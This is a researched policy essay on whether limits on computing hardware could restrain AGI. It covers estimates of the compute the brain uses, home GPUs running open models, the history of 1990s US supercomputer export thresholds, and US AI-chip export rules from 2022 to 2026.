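The human brain is the only existing system that can do everything an AGI is supposed to do, so researchers have tried to estimate how much computing power would match it. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. A single H100 chip has a peak 16-bit speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s.

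Carlsmith relies most on a count of the signals between brain cells. These cells, called neurons, send electrical pulses, or spikes, to one another across connections called synapses. Multiplying the number of synapses by the rate of spikes and the arithmetic needed to imitate each one gives

(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per spike) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

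One FLOP is enough for a simple model of how a spike affects the next neuron, and 100 allows for complications. Software would also have to calculate when each of the brain's 10^11 neurons fires. Carlsmith allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for that, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s in total, the same range as for the effects of spikes. He thinks learning probably fits within that range too, but considers this a significant source of uncertainty.

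His other methods give a wider range of estimates. One scales up from a part of the brain that computers can imitate. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina does the equivalent of 10^9 calculations a second, which implies 10^12 to 10^15 for the whole brain. Neural networks that more accurately predict the firing of retinal cells use far more arithmetic and imply 10^16 to 10^20. Another method derives an upper limit from the brain's energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and at the thermodynamic minimum of 3×10^-21 joules per bit it could erase at most about 7×10^21 bits a second.

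All of these figures measure arithmetic and leave out memory and the speed of reading it. They include the learning that a brain does during its life but not the computation needed to train an AI system. They also show what would be enough, which may be well above the minimum. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough, though a better design might use fewer.

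The first AGI might also be far less efficient than a brain. AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* describes a scenario in which early software needs hardware costing a thousand times as much as a human worker and does a thousand times the work. In another scenario, the first human-like software runs on much less hardware, so its owners could quickly make it superhuman by adding more.

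### The case that a home computer is enough

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the most detailed case for a low hardware requirement. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% probability that a gaming PC with an RTX 4090, then Nvidia's best consumer graphics card, could run an AGI at human speed. By AGI he meant a system that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, and he allowed about three years for refinement after the method became widely known.

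Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's calculation but uses the low end of most of its inputs, which gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. He would then divide this by perhaps another 100, because good software would carry out the brain's method directly instead of imitating its cells. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but would take vastly longer to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Byrnes admits that he doesn't justify the factor of 100. Even without that reduction, his estimate is close to the RTX 4090's 8.3×10^13 FLOP/s.

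Byrnes's estimate of memory is weaker. He guessed that a tenth of the brain's cortex stores roughly what a language model knows, and scaled that up to about 10 gigabytes for an adult brain. In 2024 he raised the figure to 100 gigabytes or less, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes and its successor, the RTX 5090, has 32, so neither card could hold 100 gigabytes on its own, but Byrnes kept his 75% estimate. If each synapse has to be counted separately, which he concedes is possible, an AGI might need 10 to 100 terabytes, or the memory of about 300 to 3,000 RTX 5090s.

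A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of Byrnes's post objected that a graphics card reaches its rated speed only when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers, whereas activity in the brain is sparse. The objection is serious because an RTX 4090 reads only about 10^12 bytes a second. If software had to fetch one byte for each of 10^13 to 10^14 spikes a second, the card would run 10 to 100 times slower than a brain. The case for a single card therefore depends on finding software that stores and retrieves knowledge far more compactly than synapses do.

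Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, goes much further. In a remark that Byrnes quotes, he said a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity got AGI onto a home computer from 1995, though coming close might take a hundred or a thousand years. Byrnes knows of no written justification for either claim and doubts the first, since a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory. If Yudkowsky's timescale is right, the second claim does little to undermine a hardware limit meant to last a few decades.

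The table compares the estimates with an RTX 5090, which performs about 10^14 FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The last column applies the overtaking formula to a cluster of 16 H100s, assuming software becomes three times as efficient each year. It counts from the date when somebody can first build an AGI at the stated cost.

| Estimate | FLOP/s to run an AGI | RTX 5090s needed | Years until 16 H100s are enough |
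|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, upper bound | 10^14 | 1 | 0 |
| Carlsmith, central figure | 10^15 | 10 | 0 |
| Carlsmith, top of main range | 10^17 | 1,000 | 1.7 |
| Forecasters on the site Metaculus, median in early 2023 | 3×10^17 | 3,000 | 2.7 |
| Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 10^21 | 10 million | 10 |

These are peak speeds, and memory requirements could considerably raise the number of cards needed. But on most of the estimates, a limit on the hardware that runs an AGI would last less than three years after the first AGI appeared.

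### How much training an AGI would take

A limit on training could last much longer, depending on how much more computing it takes to train an AGI than to run one. Byrnes notes that raising a person to be a competent engineer at 20 takes about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of that engineer's work. For AI, he cites the AI strategy writer Holden Karnofsky's estimate that the ratio is several hundred million.

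A system that runs at 10^14 FLOP/s performs about 3×10^21 FLOP in a year. If training it takes 20 times as much, the total is 6×10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in four months. This is less than a tenth of the level at which the draft treaty would ban training. If training takes 300 million times as much as a year of running, the total is about 10^30 FLOP, and Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, would need some 50 years. By the overtaking formula, it would then be about 14 years before 16 H100s could complete the training in a year, even if software became three times as efficient every year.

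Nobody has published a method that learns as efficiently as a person. According to Byrnes, the researcher Carl Shulman has suggested one explanation for the gap, that a brain of human size would ideally learn for millions of years but evolution did not favor such a long childhood. Byrnes doubts that this explains most of the gap and suspects that the brain uses a different kind of algorithm. If he is right, a limit on training compute would work only until somebody finds that algorithm, and the search may not take much hardware.

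Byrnes adds that the ratio may matter little for policy, because criminals will eventually get hold of the weights of any trained AGI, and modifying a trained model takes far less compute than training it. This is a good objection to licensing a few companies to train an AGI. It has less force against banning the training altogether, because there would then be no weights to steal.

### How soon leading models run on a home computer

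Current models offer more direct evidence about the hardware needed to run AI. Epoch AI compared the best models of each period with the best open models that could run on one high-end gaming card. It assumed 4-bit weights, which take up about 0.54 bytes each, including some overhead. On an RTX 4090, 27 billion weights fill 13.6 gibibytes (a slightly larger unit than the gigabyte), the model's record of the text so far fills 6.6, and other software takes 2. Together they use almost all of the card's 22.4 gibibytes. An RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, has room for about 40 billion weights.

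The latest measurement covers models released up to August 2025, and its result depends on the test:

| Test | Average lag behind the best models |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond, difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, votes by users comparing answers | 12.4 months |

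The lag in ordinary use is probably longer. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, and the lag was longest where users judged the answers themselves. The calculation also allows for only about 8,000 tokens of text, but reasoning models could already average 20,000 per answer. At that length, the record of the text grows to 15 gibibytes, which leaves room on an RTX 5090 for about 25 billion weights instead of 40 billion.

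Newer figures cover open models of any size, most of which need more than a gaming graphics card to run. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, according to Epoch AI's general index of ability. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the lag in hacking and other cyber skills was six to seven months in October.

Open models that run on laptops have also improved quickly. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracked the best open model that would run on the most expensive MacBook Pro. Its score on a fixed benchmark rose from 10 to 47 in the two years to May 2026, although the hardware hardly changed. A doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have taken it to 20. Benchmark points don't measure ability in equal steps, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that better models contributed far more to the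 gain than better laptops.

One recent forecast implies a longer lag than Epoch AI measured. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) expects a single RTX 5090 to match GLM 5.2, a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in roughly 18 months. If GLM 5.2 was four months behind the closed models, as leading open models are on average, the total lag would be 22 months. Osman runs a company that promotes AI on local machines, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the delay. A home computer would match the best models of December 2026 in the second half of 2027 if Epoch AI's lag holds, or in about October 2028 if the lag is 22 months.

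These lags are a problem for any plan to control a dangerous model after its release, because inspectors would have two years at most before it ran in people's homes. They matter much less for a ban on large training runs. A home computer can run the small models in Epoch AI's data, but companies trained them on far larger clusters, often by distilling stronger models that such a ban would also prevent.

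### The case that large clusters will stay necessary

The opposing view is that the most dangerous abilities will keep depending on scale. In 2022, Windows on Theory's *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* estimated, with large uncertainty, that AGI might require models with 10 to 100 trillion weights, on the optimistic assumption that scale alone is enough. Even with 4-bit weights, such a model would take up 5 to 54 terabytes. The 16 H100s that the draft treaty would leave unsupervised have 1.3 terabytes of memory in total, so a limit at that level would restrict running the model as well as training it.

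Gundlach and colleagues, whose estimate of falling prices appears above, also found in *The Price of Progress* that the total cost of running each benchmark had stayed flat or risen, because better models are larger and reason for longer. The running costs alone for one result on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, were reportedly $3,000. But among models at the highest level of performance on GPQA-Diamond, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 31 a year. The newest abilities therefore take a lot of hardware when they first appear, and much less soon afterwards.

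Speed is a more lasting advantage of large clusters. An RTX 4090 must read about 15 gigabytes of weights for each token, so it can produce at most about 70 tokens a second when handling one request at a time. At that rate, a billion-token project would take more than five months. A cluster could run thousands of copies at once and, if the work can easily be split among them, finish in hours. This speed matters greatly for automated AI research or an attack on many computer networks at once, but less for designing a pathogen, if one slow system is enough.

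Byrnes considers the objection that the first AGIs will be so inefficient that they barely run on the world's largest clusters, and that friendly AGIs could then help with whatever follows. He answers that people run far more experiments on small clusters than on large ones, so a start-up or a university group might find a much better algorithm first. The evidence from language models so far favours large clusters, but it doesn't rule out such a discovery. If the strongest systems continue to need large clusters, a hardware limit could hold them back for as long as inspectors can find those clusters, even as home computers become able to run systems with older abilities.

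### Whether a limit could allow only unsafe systems

*The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* argues that a lower limit can sometimes be more dangerous, even though all this uncertainty seems to favour a very low one. The least hardware that could run an ethical AGI, meaning one that reliably avoids harming others, can't be less than the least that could run any AGI. It is probably more, because a designer could take an ethical AGI and save hardware by removing the parts that work out whom its actions would hurt. A limit between these two amounts would then allow unethical AGIs and rule out ethical ones.

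The essay uses the example of MIRI's proposed limit of 15,840 trillion FLOP/s, the peak 16-bit performance of 16 H100s. It shares Byrnes and Yudkowsky's view that a good home computer can probably run an AGI. If so, A is well below the limit, but nobody knows whether E is also below it.

The first step of the argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the difference is large. Developers of current language models teach safe behaviour largely by adjusting weights the model already has, which takes no extra hardware when the model runs. Outside checks do take extra hardware, and the total would double if a second model of the same size had to review everything the first one did. Software that improves threefold each year would offset that doubling in under eight months, so a fixed limit wouldn't stay between the two requirements for long. If safety took a thousand times the hardware, offsetting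 it at the same rate would take more than six years.

A commenter made a similar point, that better methods for understanding models could cut the extra hardware needed for safety from a thousandfold to twofold. The author replied that A and E are physical minimums, which don't depend on what anyone knows. This makes the argument harder to apply, because developers working under a limit will use the methods they have, which may need far more hardware than the minimum. A limit above A could therefore still stop them for decades.

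The conclusion also depends on how likely anyone is to build an AGI at all. Suppose an AGI built without a strict limit would be unethical 90% of the time, which matches the author's example of a 10% chance of survival. A limit in the gap raises that figure to 100%, so it makes disaster more likely overall only if it cuts the chance of anyone building an AGI by less than a tenth. If an AGI built without the limit would be unethical only half the time, the limit would have to halve the chance of anyone building one to break even.

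A higher limit doesn't guarantee an ethical AGI either, since hardware that can run one can also run an unethical AGI. The argument is strongest against a limit that governments set just below what careful developers need and that barely slows careless ones.

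## American limits on supercomputer exports in the 1990s

Governments tried to limit computing hardware long before AI chips existed. In the 1990s the United States required a licence to export any computer above a threshold speed to countries such as China and Russia. Ordinary computers kept catching up with the threshold, and between 1993 and 2002 the government raised the threshold almost a thousandfold.

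American officials limited supercomputer exports to keep potential enemies from using fast computers to design nuclear weapons, break codes and detect submarines. In *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart describe how the policy developed. Until the mid-1980s, the United States controlled exports of nearly all computers to communist countries. Then manufacturers around the world began selling personal computers by the million, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on the first models. From then on, the rules had to distinguish ordinary computers from fast ones.

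The United States and Japan, the main makers of supercomputers, at first agreed on a list of about ten named machines. In 1991 they replaced the list with a threshold of 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. An exporter could calculate a computer's MTOPS from its hardware specifications without running a program. MTOPS are roughly comparable to millions of FLOP/s, but the measure also counts operations on whole numbers and adjusts for the length of the numbers. Like the peak speed of an AI chip, it largely ignores memory and the links between processors.

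### Four tiers of countries and a law on raising the threshold

In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers by risk, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. Buyers in tier 1, mainly in Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Buyers in tier 2, which covered much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Eastern Europe, needed a licence for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. In tier 3, which included China, Russia and India, the limit was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military buyers. Countries in tier 4, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy practically nothing.

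Exporters now had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was military. Licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997, and exporters sent 77 fast computers to China without individual licences in less than two years. Some sales were illegal. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 17 computers, and in July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to breaking the export laws.

Congress tightened the rules in November 1997 through the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998. Exporters had to notify the government before selling a computer rated above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and officials had ten days to object. The President also had to justify each increase in the threshold to Congress, addressing the supply of such computers from other countries, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on American security.

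McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace the thresholds for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia:

| Date of change | Threshold in MTOPS | Rise over the previous threshold |
|---|---|---|
| In force in 1993 | 195 | |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7× |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7× |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8× |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6× |
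| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4× |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0× |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2× |

The first two figures were general definitions of a supercomputer, because the tiers did not exist yet. Military buyers in tier 3 had a lower threshold than civilian buyers until August 2000, when a single threshold replaced the two.

### Why the threshold rose faster than chips improved

The threshold rose 974-fold in about eight years. Doubling every 18 months, the popular version of Moore's law, would produce only a 40-fold rise over that time, and doubling every two years would produce a 16-fold rise. Even the faster rate leaves a factor of 24 unexplained.

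Much of the unexplained factor of 24 comes from the outdated starting level. The 195 MTOPS threshold was only a little above the speed of the Cray-1, a supercomputer of the 1970s. When President Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee complained that the company's workstations now exceeded the limit. Goodman and colleagues estimated that by mid-1995 governments could no longer control computers of about 4,200 MTOPS. The threshold of 190,000 MTOPS six and a half years later was 45 times that level, while Moore's law, with a doubling every 18 months, gives a 20-fold rise. Using this more realistic starting level reduces the unexplained factor to about two.

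However, parallel processors had already pushed up the 1995 level. Most workstation makers began to put several processors in one machine after 1992, and the speed of such machines rose about a hundredfold within three years. The outdated threshold and the spread of parallel processors are therefore overlapping explanations.

The contribution of parallel processors is easier to measure in the last increases. In August 2000 the government set the threshold at 28,000, just above the 26,000 rating of an upcoming eight-processor computer. In January 2002 it raised the threshold to 190,000, which would allow sales of a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. The computer officials used as their benchmark was now 7.3 times as fast as the one 16 months earlier. Faster processors account for a factor of 1.8, almost exactly what doubling every 18 months predicts. The remaining factor of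 four comes from the increase from eight processors to 32.

Industry pressure strongly influenced the choice of a 32-processor machine. One Itanium was rated at 6,500 MTOPS, so eight would have reached at most 52,000, below the 85,000 that the rules already allowed. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) traces the change to a letter from a coalition of computer companies in August 2001. Industry representatives told Defense Department officials that 32-processor servers would go on sale in large numbers in early 2002, and that foreign competitors would take the market if the threshold stayed where it was. They described China as the most important market in the long term.

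The Commerce Department replied that the letter was not the only reason. Most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinates export controls, wanted to stop controlling computers altogether. But Defense officials said the figure of 190,000 was based on the market and on what the government believed it could control, not on military uses. Computers at or below that level nevertheless met 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs.

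### A test for a sensible threshold

Goodman and colleagues had proposed a more principled way to choose the number. They reasoned that export limits make sense only if important military work needs fast computers, if hostile countries are able to do that work, and if governments can control the computers. A sensible threshold therefore has to satisfy

fastest uncontrollable computer < threshold < least speed that an important use needs

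The lower bound for an export threshold is the performance of the fastest computer that a hostile country could buy or build despite the rules. A threshold below that level burdens exporters without keeping such computers from hostile countries. The upper bound is the performance needed for the least demanding important use that those computers can't handle. A threshold above that level would allow the export of computers capable of that use.

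The study put the lower bound of controllable performance in mid-1995 at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military uses, including the development of acoustic sensors, began at about 7,000, and another, including military weather forecasting, at about 10,000. That left a range of roughly 5,000 to 7,000 for the threshold. The government chose the top of that range for civilian buyers in tier 3. Its threshold for military buyers, 2,000, was well below the lower bound, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had arrived at that figure.

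Whether a computer is controllable depends largely on how it is sold. A manufacturer can keep track of a dozen machines but not tens of thousands. Companies' estimates of when tracking becomes difficult ranged from about 200 machines to several thousand. Computers that cost less than half a million dollars sold widely because many university and corporate departments could afford them. Manufacturers often sold these machines through dealers and did not always know who the final buyer was.

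Buyers could also upgrade a computer after delivery. In 1994 Silicon Graphics sold a two-processor machine, which was below the export threshold, for $128,000. The owner could add processor boards until it matched the 18-processor version, which cost $1.2 million. Goodman and colleagues assumed that such a model became uncontrollable about two years after its first sale, when many were in use and owners had begun to resell them.

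Faster chips and mass sales then pushed up the lower bound. The study forecast that it would reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997, exceeding the speed needed for the least demanding of the important uses, and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Better algorithms were also reducing the speed that each use required, as software progress now does for AI. In 1995, computers that export limits could not effectively control already matched about half of the world's 500 fastest installations. Many weapons projects needed much less computing power. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a report that engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS.

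Goodman and colleagues recommended reviewing the threshold at least once a year. Instead, the government left the civilian figure at 7,000 for three and a half years and then raised it five times in two and a half years.

GAO's 1998 report criticised the study for offering no empirical evidence that these computers were uncontrollable. The study had also not estimated the cost of tracking them. GAO found few suppliers outside the United States. American companies dominated foreign sales, Japan and Germany had similar export controls, and computers built in China, India and Russia seemed to reach only about 2,000 to 2,500 MTOPS. Government agencies told GAO they had no evidence that any country had secretly enlarged an exported computer beyond the limit.

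This is a fair criticism of the study's precise figures. But the lack of known cases is weak evidence that the controls worked, because American inspectors were rarely able to check the computers. China did not agree to inspections until June 1998, and an inspector could confirm that a computer was in the right place without learning how it was being used.

In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and a new co-author, Patrick Homer, applied the test again. They concluded that the limits were still workable but much weaker than before. They found few uses that were extremely important, likely to interest a hostile country and dependent on computers that governments could still control.

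### Clusters of ordinary computers

The 1995 study had mostly left clusters out of its lower bound, although it considered them uncontrollable. Anyone could connect ordinary workstations with commercial network equipment and coordinate them with free software from the internet.

In May 1999, an advisory committee to the Commerce Department reported that people had built clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, far above the civilian threshold for tier 3 countries, which was then 7,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) notes that even the August 2000 threshold, 28,000, was only two-fifths of what clusters had achieved. The fastest mass-market processor at that time was rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, so about 20 of them would add up to 70,000. The report includes a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. GAO concluded that the system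 was ineffective because it controlled individual machines and could not stop buyers from linking them.

A cluster rated at 70,000 MTOPS couldn't necessarily do the work of a single computer with that rating, however. In 1995 the networks between workstations had 10 to 100 times worse bandwidth and delay than the links inside an integrated machine. Goodman and colleagues cite tests in which clusters performed well on molecular dynamics, where each workstation could do a lot of work before exchanging data, but poorly on weather prediction. Most programs sped up reasonably well on up to 8 or 12 workstations, but few gained much from more. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand.

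In an October 2001 study, the Defense Department found that clusters did not match the overall performance of integrated American machines. It concluded that foreign clusters did not justify lifting controls on every class of fast computer. But two of the department's policy offices believed that foreign countries could build clusters faster than 190,000 MTOPS, which would make all the controls ineffective. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the Defense Technology Security Administration thought that those countries still faced serious obstacles.

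The State Department argued that clusters could replace controlled machines in the vast majority of uses, even if the work took slightly longer. It noted that Los Alamos and Livermore, the American nuclear weapons laboratories, were moving towards clusters. It added that some of the countries subject to the controls might be among the best at writing the software that clusters needed.

GAO found much weaker evidence for the other justification, that integrated machines of 190,000 MTOPS would soon be on sale everywhere. The President's report to Congress had named ten companies that would supply 32-processor Itanium servers in early 2002. GAO contacted all ten and found that by May only one, the American company Unisys, was making them. The other nine planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans to start, because they saw too little software and too small a market. A market research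 firm had recorded no sales of these servers in the first quarter. Unisys's director of government affairs also co-chaired the coalition that had asked for the higher threshold.

The Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign supply, and its own data suggested that little business was at stake. In 2001 it received only 16 applications to export computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more. It rejected only one, and those it approved included six for sales to China.

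GAO's two findings are compatible. Clusters could get around the limit, but they were slower, less reliable and took more staff time than a finished machine, which the higher threshold let the same buyers order instead. How much these drawbacks mattered depended on the work. Goodman and colleagues judged that about two-thirds of the weapons research and testing programmes they examined could manage on clusters or networks of computers whose export could not be controlled, so a limit on single machines did little to stop those programmes. The limit could still delay the rest, and for them the 2002 increase seems to have come too early. Nobody measured how long the delay was, because the government never completed the studies of military effects that Congress had required.

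### The end of MTOPS

The government loosened most of the remaining rules. It merged tiers 1 and 2 in 2001, and exporters no longer had to announce tier 3 sales in advance from 20 March that year, according to the *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, a notice from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. In January 2003 the government lifted restrictions on most exports of general-purpose processors, except to countries it accused of supporting terrorism and to military users in countries such as China and Russia. However, Congress kept the 1997 law, and in May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing it.

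Officials and companies had agreed for years that MTOPS was outdated. Experts who met in December 1997 found that it could misstate a computer's real performance by a factor of two. Critics had also proposed controlling the network equipment that connects computers, but others objected that many countries sold it cheaply.

In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted a new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which the United States introduced in 2006. It counts only additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long, in trillions per second, weighted by processor type. In August 2026 the Export Administration Regulations still required APP figures in licence applications for computers. The measure suits scientific computing, but it leaves out the 16-bit and shorter arithmetic that AI chips mostly do.

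### Differences between 1990s computers and AI chips

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) justifies the present limits on AI chips in similar terms, citing weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and surveillance. Aggregation is an even greater problem for these limits than for the old ones. Weather models ran badly on clusters because their parts had to exchange data constantly, but developers have learned to divide AI training among tens of thousands of chips. The Defense Department's point that many small machines are a poor substitute for one large one is therefore less reassuring now. Large training runs still need much faster links than a 1990s office network provided, so controls on networking equipment might work better today.

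The 1990s also show the danger of relying on companies to predict what will soon be widely available. A government that limits AI chips likewise needs independent figures on supply.

The biggest difference between these computers and today's AI chips is who buys them. The processors in a fast computer of 2000 were much the same as those in offices and homes, so governments could not have restricted them without restricting ordinary computing. By 2004 most new desktop computers were rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, about the level for which a civilian buyer in China had needed a licence a few years earlier. The leading AI chips, by contrast, are separate products that few factories can make, and five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Gaming cards are more like the processors of 2000, because millions of people buy them and they can also run AI models.

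Today's AI supercomputers are also far larger than the machines covered by the earlier limits. In 2000, a buyer could exceed the American threshold with about ten of the fastest mass-market processors. Nobody could buy the 1.5 million H100-equivalents of Colossus 2 through a few dealers or hide them in a university department. Computer makers expected to lose track of a product once there were a few thousand units. AI chips passed that number long ago, but inspectors could still find most of them because so many are in a few dozen large sites.

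That advantage disappears if the limit is very low. The draft treaty on superintelligence would begin supervision at 16 H100s, which cost about $400,000. Goodman and colleagues expected computers costing less than half a million dollars to spread through universities and companies. Inspectors enforcing such a limit would have to keep track of thousands of small buyers, as American officials had to in the 1990s. But they could start with the few companies that make the chips, an advantage those officials lacked.

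## American limits on AI chip exports since 2022

The American rules of the 1990s limited exports of whole computers. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence for selling the fastest AI chips to China. The main threshold for AI chips, 4,800, has never risen, unlike the old MTOPS threshold, but since January 2026 officials have been willing to consider licences for some chips far above it.

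### How the rules define a controlled chip

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processed, had to reach 4,800, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of 2020, met both, but exceeded the first by only 4%.

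A chip maker could comply with the rule by slowing either a chip's arithmetic or its links to other chips, and Nvidia slowed the links. It sold China the A800 and later the H800, which matched the A100 and the H100 in arithmetic but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. Chinese developers still trained large models on these chips. DeepSeek, for example, trained DeepSeek-V3 on about 2,000 H800s. A year after issuing the rule, BIS concluded that some chips outside it could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones.

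In October 2023 BIS kept the measure of speed times bit length, under the name TPP, and replaced link speed with performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres

If a chip handles several number formats, the format that gives the highest result counts. For the H100, the 16-bit and 8-bit speeds, in trillions of operations a second, give the same TPP:

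16 × 989.5 = 8 × 1,979 = 15,832

The H100 has about 814 square millimetres of silicon, so its density is 19.4. The rule puts data-centre chips into three groups:

| TPP and performance density | Sale to China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|
| TPP of at least 4,800, or TPP of at least 1,600 with density of at least 5.92 | Needs a licence, which officials normally refuse |
| TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 with density of 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP of at least 1,600 with density of 3.2 to 5.92 | Needs advance notice, so that officials can assess the risk |
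| Anything lower | Unrestricted |

The rule limits density because buyers can combine small chips. If a manufacturer divided the H100's design into four smaller chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, which is under 4,800, but the rule would still restrict them because their density would remain 19.4. If it divided the design into ten, each chip would have a TPP of 1,583, just below the level at which density starts to count. The rule therefore makes combining chips much harder but still possible, since each of the ten would need its own memory and links to contribute a tenth of an H100.

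Nvidia then made another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits, using the same silicon as the H100. Its TPP is about 2,370, 1% below the threshold of 2,400, and its density is 2.9, 9% below the threshold of 3.2. Its memory, which the rule didn't count, is faster than the H100's. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for inference.

### Gaming cards above the threshold

The threshold of 4,800 suited the data-centre chips of 2020, but gaming cards soon reached it. The RTX 3090, Nvidia's top gaming card of that year, performs about 142 trillion 16-bit operations a second with its matrix circuits, for a TPP of 2,272. Its successor of 2022, the RTX 4090, performs about 330 trillion:

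16 × 330.3 = 5,285

In two years the best gaming card had gone from less than half the threshold to 10% above it.

BIS foresaw part of this problem. The 2023 rule exempts chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, so that the lower thresholds wouldn't gradually cover more consumer products. But the exemption applies only to chips below 4,800. The RTX 4090 exceeds that limit, so an exporter has to notify BIS before sending one to China. Nvidia introduced a slower version, the RTX 4090D, for Chinese customers.

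Newer cards go further past the TPP limit of 4,800. The RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card, performs 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 8,000. At the long-run growth rate of 36% a year, the successor to a card that is now at a third of the limit would exceed it in less than four years. If officials keep the limit at 4,800, they will have to regulate more and more ordinary products, as they did with personal computers and workstations before 1994.

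### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers for AI chip licences, much like the tiers of 1996. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence to export the H20, which earlier limits had not covered. It later allowed limited sales again, according to the Institute for Progress' *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025). The H20 has about 7% of the TPP of the B200, the Blackwell chip that American companies were buying by then.

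Nvidia also wanted to sell China the B30A, which would have half the performance of its flagship B300 at half the price. For a large buyer, two B30As would be nearly as good as one B300, so limiting China to the smaller chip would have restricted it very little. During trade negotiations, President Trump refused to allow the sale.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that the H200 could go to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the American government, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, officials now consider each export application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory bandwidth was not limited under the 2023 rule. An independent American laboratory has to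 test a sample of the chips before export. Total shipments of a chip model to China may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States.

The new figure of 21,000 is more than four times the 4,800 threshold and closely fits existing products. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* calculates a TPP of 20,800 for AMD's MI325X, 1% below the limit. In 2002, officials similarly chose their threshold to fit a particular class of server.

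Later changes in 2026 restricted who may use the chips. On 31 May, BIS confirmed that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for advanced chips wherever the company is, although officials disagreed about whether a loophole had ever existed, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). A rule of 19 November covered renting. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing, according to the American law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also extended the chip licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American buyers there, and formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the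 limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

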